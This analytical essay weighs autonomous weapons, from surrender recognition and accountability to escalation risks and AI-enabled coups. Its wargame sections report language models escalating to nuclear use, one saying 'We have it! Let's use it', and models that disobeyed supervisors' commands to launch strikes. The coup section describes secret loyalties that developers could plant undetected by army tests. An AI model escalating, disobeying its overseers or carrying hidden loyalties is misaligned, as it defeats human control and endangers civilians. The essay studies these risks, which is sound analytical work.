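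Better AI probably does answer the objection for the standard gestures of surrender. Arkin nonetheless lists recognising people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, among the "profound technological challenges". That group includes the wounded, and an unconscious man cannot raise his hands. A soldier who is unsure can shout an instruction and see whether the other man obeys. A small drone with one warhead may have no way to do this, and it cannot take a prisoner.

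If raised hands reliably stopped every drone, soldiers under attack would learn to raise their hands, wait for the drone to leave and pick up their rifles again. The army using the drones would then be tempted to make them less likely to hold fire, which would endanger people who were really surrendering. More accurate recognition of surrender cannot remove that temptation, but having soldiers who could follow the drones and take prisoners would reduce it.

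### Can software decide what a bridge is worth?

The proportionality rule requires an attacker to estimate the military advantage and the harm to civilians, and then compare them. Software already helps estimate the harm, because armies have formal methods for predicting blast effects. Heller argues that accurate weapons also make the problem easier, since a tiny charge that kills only its target raises no question of proportionality.

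Military advantage is harder to judge, because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal if the enemy's reserves will cross it tonight, and almost nothing if the enemy surrendered an hour ago. A capable AI could take the plan into account if its users supplied it, but a weapon that had lost its communications link would not receive changes to it.

One proposal for the final comparison is to count lives, setting the civilians an attack will probably kill against the lives it will probably save. That works badly when the comparison is between a city's power supply and one tank with four soldiers in it. This difficulty also affects testing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 benchmark, treats any strike that a language model chooses against a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of the law. It places strikes on infrastructure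 that soldiers and civilians both use in a "grey zone", where a high count of strikes shows only that the attacks need careful assessment.

Heller replies that humans are no better at this, and that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply the test. He may be right. But if the test has no correct answer, even a more intelligent machine cannot find one, and somebody has to choose how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. A programmer who writes that number into a weapon makes the choice in advance, for bridges and civilians he or she has never seen. This is at least consistent, and outsiders could inspect the number if the army published it. But the weapon will apply the same number even when any sensible officer would reconsider.

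### Dignity

Some critics would object even to a machine that applied every rule perfectly. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that something "bloodless and without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to a decision to kill. On this view, a person selected and killed by a machine is reduced to an object to be processed, because nothing in the process understands what it means to take a life.

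Heller answers that modern war is full of such deaths. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not recognise the humanity of anyone below, and American drones have often attacked groups of unidentified men because their behaviour looked suspicious. A victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a program launched the missile. Most people would presumably prefer an accurate machine to a careless or hateful human.

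These comparisons show that the dignity objection applies to other weapons as well as autonomous ones. It may still be a good objection, since someone who cares about dignity may think that anonymous drone strikes were wrong too. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) finds the foundations of the argument weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a ban. He also admits that if autonomous weapons killed fewer non-combatants than human troops, there would be a strong case for using them.

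Better AI could overcome the objection only if it really understood what it was doing. It is far from clear how anyone would know that it did, and sending a machine with that understanding to war would raise further moral questions.

The argument from dignity is hard to accept if having a human make the decision to kill means that more civilians die. It is much stronger when the two methods are about equally safe, and is then a reason to prefer the one in which a person has to decide.

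A related argument is that a weapon that attacks every lawful target removes the mercy soldiers sometimes show. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view, and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the trenches were. The law allowed either choice. Heller notes, however, that an army whose soldiers often showed such mercy would lose its wars.

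### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Even a machine that made fewer errors than soldiers would make some. In *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with a later Article 36 paper, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has identified them correctly, but has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

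Blaming the programmers is fair if they were negligent. But the manufacturer may have warned buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then the people who used it anyway took on the risk. And if the system learns from experience, its programmers can neither predict nor control everything it does. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after they have grown up and left home.

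The commanding officer could be held responsible for the weapon's errors because the officer chose to send it, much as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is good enough for existing weapons, but unfair once the machine chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it attacks.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but people could hold it responsible only if they could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering that others can take seriously. Switching off a robot would not make anyone feel that justice had been done. If a machine could suffer in that way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as serious as sending a human soldier, so the army would lose its original reason for building it.

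Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but too immature to bear full responsibility. He believes someone must be answerable for deaths in war, out of respect for the dead and because the laws of war would otherwise bind nobody. He concludes that it is wrong to use weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

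This objection, unlike most objections to autonomous weapons, gets stronger as AI improves. The munition that dives on anything resembling a tank is still close to artillery, and its commander can answer for choosing where and when to use it. An AI agent that works out for itself how to achieve a mission is closer to Sparrow's aircraft. Sparrow also saw that human approval would not entirely solve the problem, because a pilot who relies on an AI's account of the situation may be approving a decision that the AI has largely made.

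### Can armies assign the blame in advance?

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military hierarchy already provides a way to decide who is responsible. Bogosian's experience supports this. He writes that when soldiers kill innocent people by mistake, the blame often falls on a commander who had improper procedures in place, and that an engineer could answer for bad software in the same way.

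Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that somebody answered for each death, and a general who had signed such an agreement would probably insist on thorough testing. But imprisoning someone for an act they could neither foresee nor prevent would be unjust even if they had consented, so the idea seems better suited to making office-holders resign than to imprisoning them.

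Heller's main reply is that soldiers create the same gap. A soldier who fires at a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly careless. Heller thinks machines should be judged by whether they would cause such blameless deaths more often than soldiers do. This answers the legal objection fairly well, but it answers Sparrow's moral objection less well, because the soldier can still explain himself to the dead man's family, and his army can discipline him for carelessness.

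Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can take too much of the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Much less attention went to the managers, who had known for some time that the plant's filters kept clogging, or to the designers of the misleading control room.

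Elish sees the same danger in self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

An officer who approves names from Lavender's list is in a similar position, because other people chose the cut-off score and the pace of work. The officer's automation bias then looks like a personal failing, even though the army could have predicted it. If an army keeps operators mainly so that somebody is accountable, it may end up with people who can be punished but control very little.

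### Three soldiers leave a trench

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to attack soldiers in a trench during a war between two states. Three of the soldiers climb out without their rifles and raise their hands, but the drone kills them.

A court would need to establish whether the attacker recognised, or "in the circumstances" should have recognised, that the people attacked were surrendering. If so, Article 41 protected them. If any soldier on the spot would have seen their raised hands, an army should not be able to escape the rule by sending a machine that cannot detect them. As Sparrow argues, sending a robot does not reduce what we owe to surrendering soldiers.

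Whether anyone is guilty of a war crime depends mostly on what people knew. The table follows Heller's account of the law, except for the remark on national law. The Rome Statute, mentioned in the table, is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

| What people knew | Who could be convicted of a war crime |
|---|---|
| The officer wanted the drone to kill soldiers who surrendered | The officer |
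| The officer was virtually certain that it would | The officer |
| The officer knew only that it might | Perhaps the officer, under customary law; not under the Rome Statute |
| The officer had no idea, but a developer knew and kept quiet | Possibly the developer |
| The officer should have checked but did not | Probably nobody, though national military law may punish neglect of duty |
| Nobody could have foreseen it | Nobody |

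Heller suggests convicting the developer of aiding and abetting, but an officer who knew nothing has committed no crime for the developer to aid. A prosecutor might do better with another rule in the Rome Statute, which covers people who commit a crime through somebody else, whether or not that person is guilty. Under either rule, the prosecutor would have to prove what the developer knew.

Command responsibility adds senior officers to the list. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This negligence standard does not close the gap, because it applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime. A drone is not a subordinate, and if the officer who launched it committed no crime, the general had none to prevent or punish.

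Once reports show that a drone kills people who surrender, an officer who launches it again can hardly plead ignorance, and neither can a general who allows it. Prosecutors may not need to identify the guilty operator. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, an international tribunal held that it can be enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

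Compensation does not depend on a conviction. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks the rules is liable to pay "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. A 1907 Hague convention has much the same rule, which matters for countries such as the United States that have not joined the Protocol. Soldiers launched the drone, so the state must answer for the three deaths even if those soldiers are all innocent. It could avoid paying by showing that nobody could reasonably have recognised the surrender.

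The dead men's government would normally have to make the claim, because courts rarely let families sue a foreign state over its conduct in war. Payment may come late and without an admission of fault. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed, but it did not accept legal liability.

If the three had been insurgents fighting their own government, the laws of war would still have protected them once they laid down their weapons. But no foreign state would normally bring a claim for them, so their families would have to go to the courts of the government that killed them, or to a human-rights court if the country accepted its jurisdiction.

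They would also need evidence, and Heller expects the digital records that autonomous weapons keep to help investigators. A video of three men with raised hands would be hard to explain away. But the army that launched the drone would have the video and could withhold it, as the Pentagon withheld its investigation of the Minab school strike.

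## Could machines escalate a crisis or repeat an error before people stop them?

A drone that kills three surrendering soldiers makes one error, which investigators may be able to review on video. The damage could be far greater if opposing systems reacted to each other faster than their commanders could intervene, or if a thousand copies of one program made the same mistake at once. Both risks grow as people become less involved in the decisions.

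### When two systems answer each other

The usual example of escalation at machine speed comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 an American investment fund began to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures with a program that set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. Each program was following its instructions and nobody had planned a crash, but at its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. It recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes.

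*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways automated systems could start a war. Autonomous aircraft or submarines from two countries might meet and react to each other in ways neither government intended, or software might retaliate automatically for a cyberattack.

In an invented example, two drone patrols meet over a disputed strait, and one fires a shot by mistake. Each side's software replies in two seconds with 1.5 times as many shots as it has just received. The 15th reply, 30 seconds after the first shot, contains about 440 shots. The exchange grows because each side fires more shots than it receives. If the software replied with half as many instead, the exchange would die out almost at once. The speed of the replies determines whether a commander can intervene. At two minutes per reply, the same 15 replies would take half an hour, which would give a commander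 time to make a phone call.

In 2010 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The software could do this because everyone was trading on the same exchange. Nobody can pause two hostile armies in this way, so they would have to agree on a procedure beforehand. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials returned to talks about AI in May 2026, and argues for mechanisms to prevent accidents between the two powers.

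An army can also limit itself without any agreement, for example by capping how many weapons its software may fire before a person has to approve more. The cap would hurt the defenders in a real attack, because the enemy could keep firing while they waited for permission.

### A thousand soldiers and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 guards are posted along a border, and a flock of birds or a faulty sensor reading looks like an attack. Each guard has a 1% chance of firing by mistake. If the guards are soldiers who judge independently, about ten fire, and almost never more than 20. If they are robots running identical software, usually none fires, but one time in a hundred they all do.

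The table compares four kinds of guard. I invented all the figures, choosing them so that the average number of mistaken shooters is always ten.

| Guards | Chance that more than 100 fire | How many fire when that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers who err independently | Practically zero | – |
| 1,000 identical copies | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 copies with some randomness | 2% | About 500 |
| 500 copies each of two unrelated programs | 2% | Usually 500 |

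A test that measured only the average error rate would show no difference between these guards. But a government can explain ten stray shots to its neighbour, while a thousand look like an invasion. Over a hundred such false alarms, there is a 63% chance that the identical copies would all fire together at least once.

Soldiers are not fully independent, since they share training, rumours and sometimes a radar picture, and one soldier's shot can prompt others to fire. Copies of a program may also behave differently from one another. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked each of eight language models the same questions about nuclear policy five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

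That randomness gives only partial protection, as the third row of the table shows. If a situation misleads a model half the time, about half of the copies will make the error at the same time. Using two unrelated programs makes it much less likely that every robot fires, but it roughly doubles the chance that 500 of them do.

Engineers can correct every copy of a program with one update, but a bad one can spread just as fast. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it in under an hour and a half.

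### What Stanislav Petrov did

People who favour human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted the warning because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

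The case shows the value of a person who can use knowledge a warning system lacks. Programmers could have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but they hadn't. The case also shows why delay helps, since radar would soon have detected any incoming missiles.

Petrov's case does not prove that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the report or waited for the radar. The case also does not prove that people are generally reliable in such moments. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov's decision is also famous because it turned out well, whereas few people might be left to discuss a false alarm that had led to nuclear war.

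A modern language model could probably make Petrov's inference about the five missiles from the same information. Whether it would act on that inference is less certain, and researchers have used war games to try to find out.

### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict. All the models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to build up their forces. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and ended one of its explanations with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and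 Llama 2 used them in about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, playing a wargame in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models simulating such teams. The game was about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine. The models could be more aggressive than people, but all three were also more likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that they were poor substitutes for a group of people who disagree.

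In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. These models are now very old. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76%. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

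All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a very aggressive action just short of total war, and a rule that occasionally made a player's choice more extreme, to imitate accidents and miscommunication, turned it into total war. Going that close to total war in a real crisis would also leave no room for an accident.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply when it would otherwise have lost, and it won 75% of them. A military that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate.

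Payne also had each model play one game against itself. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model is very little evidence, but it suggests that if rival countries bought the same model, its tendencies could either calm a crisis or make it much worse.

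### Are games decisions?

Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. There is also evidence that game design produces much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute escalation to training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson accept that they ran each game too few times to settle which explanation is right.

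In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) designed a scenario in which launching a nuclear strike was the winning move. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, and several recommended a launch almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs when its side was already winning, but never when the prompt was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. An army that added one such instruction to every copy of its software could unintentionally change how all of them behave.

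The objection about goals is a good reason not to read Payne's 95% as a forecast. But an army would also give its software an objective, such as holding an island, so the objection is less reassuring about actual use. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised coercion, and escalation fell sharply when it emphasised norms.

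The results of the largest recent test are much less alarming. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, although they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Models advising North Korea chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time, compared with 10% for models advising the United States.

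The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and two players, so roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. A low rate per decision can therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. Opponents reacting to each other could explain much of the remaining difference.

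Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended war games should be used today to find faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. A game that goes badly can reveal such a fault, but the system may still be unsafe even if the game goes well.

### Can an army just order its machines to hold fire?

Arkin's point that robots need not fire out of fear applies to crises too, since an army can order a robot to let the other side shoot first. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, which found a preference for holding fire, gives this some support.

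Simple instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and its use of nuclear weapons to zero. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But less randomness also makes copies of a model more alike, so an army that reduced it might have fewer errors but larger ones, because many copies could make the same error at once.

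Orders don't always work either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. A conventional program with a fixed rule against firing first is more dependable than a language model instructed not to, if the program correctly recognises who fired. But a commander may still cancel the rule if waiting would let the enemy destroy the robots on the ground.

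### Do lost robots calm a crisis?

Defenders of autonomous weapons also argue that a clash between machines is easier to settle than one between soldiers, because a government can accept money for a lost drone and there are no soldiers' deaths to anger the public. On this view, a sudden firefight between robots need not lead to war, just as the 2010 stock market flash crash did not lead to a recession.

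Two American decisions in 2019 offer some support for the idea that states are less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a person. In June, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then cancelled them, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States bombed the militia it blamed, killing about 25 people. The two decisions had other causes too, but Trump would probably have found it harder to cancel the strikes if the Global Hawk had carried a crew.

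The calming effect disappears if a robot kills someone, for example by sinking a patrol boat with its crew. The effect may also encourage recklessness. Iran may have been more willing to shoot because nobody was on board, and a government that risks only machines can send them closer to a rival's coast and do so more often. If a clash between robots is one-fifth as likely to start a war as a clash between crews, replacing the crews lowers the risk only if clashes become less than five times as common.

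## What happens when a ruler no longer needs soldiers to obey?

Replacing crews with machines also changes a government's position at home. A ruler who wants to arrest a parliament or clear a square of protesters needs people with guns to do it, and they sometimes refuse.

### Why a good army is a risk to a dictator

Forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In the usual account, a ruler who fears a coup keeps the army weak or divided, and builds a competent one only under serious threat from rebels or foreign enemies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute part of this account, arguing that a strong external threat can make officers more loyal because if they overthrow the government, they also have to defeat its enemies.

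Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a second kind of disloyalty. An army can bring down a ruler without seizing power, by staying in its barracks and letting an uprising succeed. Competent armies have less reason to save the ruler because they often survive a change of regime intact.

Suppose, for illustration, that a general's position is worth 10 to him and that he loses it if he ends up on the losing side. If he fires on the crowd, the ruler has an 80% chance of surviving, but the danger and remorse from the killing subtract 2, so firing is worth 6 to him. A coup has a 50% chance of success and would give him a position worth 11, so it is worth 5.5. If he does nothing, the crowd wins, and this is his best choice if he thinks the next government is more than 60% likely to keep him on.

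A respected professional might put his chance of doing well under a new regime at 90%, while the ruler's cousin, who got his command through the family, might put his at 10%, so he will fight for the ruler. Paine concludes that rulers prefer a competent army only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite, including the officers.

Other rulers keep their commanders loyal by sharing power with them. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine use such bargains to explain why governments founded by rebels tend to last so long.

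Obedient machines would free a ruler from this dilemma. They could be highly competent but would have no careers to protect under the next government, so the ruler could get both ability and loyalty without sharing any power.

### What defection does for protesters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. They argue this is partly because peaceful campaigns are more likely to win over members of the security forces, while an armed campaign gives those forces a reason to fight back.

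Size and variety help too, since a broad movement is more likely to include people with personal ties to soldiers and police. According to Peter Levine's summary of Chenoweth and Stephan's later book of the same title, 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections.

These figures don't prove that defections cause success. Soldiers also abandon a government because they expect it to fall, and people may be more willing to protest peacefully where they already doubt that the army will shoot. The data end in 2006, before facial recognition and cheap drones became common. But a ruler whose soldiers leave, for whatever reason, loses the means to clear protesters from the streets.

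### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several officers who obstructed the operation. Military helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly, but told his troops not to cross the bridge that led there.

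The helicopters arrived at about 11:40 p.m., some 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have. At 1:02 a.m. the lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it a few hours later. The delay left the soldiers who came by helicopter about 80 minutes to stop the vote instead of about two hours, and it let more lawmakers get inside before the soldiers landed.

Other troops had orders to seize computer servers at the National Election Commission. All seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected. Soldiers who went to the commission anyway took no servers. They passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to an opposition lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024).

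Who ordered what is still in dispute. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Army Special Warfare Command, said he received an order to drag lawmakers out but "did not relay it", according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). One of his brigade commanders contradicted him, saying that Kwak called shortly before 1 a.m. and passed on an order from the president to break down the door, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Yoon denied giving any such order, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). The troops' actions are clearer. They broke windows and furniture but didn't shoot at anyone or stop the vote.

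Refusals were only part of the reason Yoon's plan failed. Lawmakers also pushed through a blockade of armed soldiers and police (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*), and citizens helped barricade the building's entrances. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed. The court found that his plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. A more ruthless president might have got further with the same soldiers.

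Many people also obeyed. Won reports that one army corps did not move after its legal director called the order illegal, while others sent troops. The national police chief did not carry out orders to arrest lawmakers, but he sent police to the Assembly, and the court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

Some of the most useful refusals came from people who were unarmed. Kim asked what the military flights were for, which a program that approved them automatically would probably not have checked. Automating the army's offices could therefore remove an obstacle to a coup even if humans still carried all the weapons.

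Yoon had less trouble with smaller operations. After his impeachment, he used security officials "like a private army" to resist arrest, in the words of a judge quoted in ABC News' *S. Korean court sentences ex-Pres. to 7 years*. Before declaring martial law, he had also approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke an attack that would give him a pretext. An appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for this on 4 December 2026, according to Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*. The people who flew those drones could have refused, but a drone flight requires the agreement of far fewer people than the occupation of a parliament.

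### What would the machines have to do?

Heather Roff applied this concern to autonomous weapons in a 2016 post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that leaders stay in power by rewarding a *winning coalition*, the group whose support is enough to keep them there. The police and soldiers who terrorise a population expect money or status in return, and they may turn on a leader who stops providing it. Autonomous weapons need neither, and Roff argues that a leader with enough of them could intimidate the coalition instead of rewarding it.

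Roff's argument requires only weapons that can pick out opponents by their faces, movements or online activity, attack them without help and learn to recognise new threats, not AI that can do every human job. She expects such weapons to spread to governments that could not develop them. Recognising a known face is now routine, but working out who intends to rebel is much harder, and Anastasopoulos and Lian's problem of false alerts applies to these weapons too. Roff also accepts that a ruler needs a bureaucracy, whose members want something in return for their support.

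A reader's comment below her article describes a version that requires much less advanced technology, in which people still operate the riot-control robots. These operators could be fewer than today's riot police and work from a few buildings, with software recording everything they do. A handful of armed loyalists could then watch many unarmed operators. Ukraine's remotely driven ground robots show that much of the hardware exists, though controlling a crowd without killing people is a different task from attacking a trench.

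Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that requires no plot. They think a government's dependence on its security forces restrains it in two ways. Its soldiers and police may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders. Each step of automation weakens both restraints, even if the ministers who approve it only want to save money or keep up with a rival country.

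Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will improve only incrementally, but they expect that machines will eventually be able to compete with people in almost every role. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would then have less reason to keep its citizens content, as is already the case in some countries that live on oil revenue.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assumes the most capable AI, with systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The paper described this as far beyond the AI of April 2025. Software has since come much closer to matching those experts than robots have to replacing soldiers.

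Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four ways that military AI could enable a coup:

- The machines openly put one leader's orders above the law.
- Their developers give them a secret loyalty that the army's tests miss.
- Someone hacks enough of them at once.
- A small group uses AI to design and build its own force quickly and in secret.

The open kind of loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority if the two conflict. A president like Yoon would then only have to give the order and see whether the robots obeyed.

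Cost would probably not stop a government for long. The paper cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 1,000 robot guards around the clock for a year would cost about $158 million at the higher rate and less than $9 million at the lower one, though today's robots could not do the job.

### How many machines are enough?

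A coup does not need a fully automated army. Suppose a ruler wants to carry out an illegal order and needs seven of the army's ten units. Each obeys with a probability of 0.7, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least seven obey is:

120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ + 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Now replace five of the units with machines that always obey. The ruler needs only two of the five remaining human units, and the chance of getting them is:

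1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 97%

The table varies the number of machine units and the way the human units decide. All the probabilities of obedience are invented.

| How the human units decide | No machines | 3 machine units | 5 machine units | 7 machine units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each obeying 70% of the time | 65% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Influenced by a shared mood | 58% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
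| All together, obeying 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Independently, each obeying 30% of the time | 1% | 13% | 47% | 100% |

The most worrying case is the bottom row, which represents an order so shocking that most units would refuse it, such as firing on a peaceful crowd. The ruler almost never succeeds with an all-human army, but he succeeds nearly half the time with five machine units.

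Real units' decisions are correlated, because their officers phone each other, watch the same news and wonder who will win. The second row therefore assumes a shared mood, which is loyal half the time and hostile the other half. Each unit obeys with a probability of 0.9 when the mood is loyal and 0.5 when it is hostile. Machines still help a great deal under this assumption.

If the human units either all obey or all refuse, five machine units make no difference, because they are too few to act alone. With seven, the ruler would be certain to succeed. Such an army could automate half its units with no visible effect on its political role, then lose its check on the ruler entirely by automating two more.

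Machines could also change what human soldiers decide. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. A colonel who knows that five units will certainly obey, and that the ruler needs only two more, has less reason to risk a trial for mutiny. If this raised each human unit's chance of obeying from 70% to 90%, the ruler would almost never fail. But the ruler could become more likely to fail if soldiers were angry enough to attack the machines. The table leaves this out, because it assumes that units that refuse stand aside.

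Seven in ten may also be far too many. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. If three machine units could seize the capital while the rest of the army stayed in its barracks, the ruler would need soldiers only to stand aside, not to obey. Paine's model suggests that competent armies often choose to do so.

### Do soldiers refuse often enough to matter?

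Soldiers have carried out many massacres, and Iran's security forces fired on crowds in January 2026. If human units obey 95% of the time, the ruler in the example succeeds 99.9% of the time without any machines, so automation adds almost nothing. Many soldiers trust their superiors. One of the generals who took part in Yoon's martial law later testified that he had believed the president's decision was legitimate, according to Reuters' *South Korean military officer says he believed Yoon's martial law 'legitimate'* (2025).

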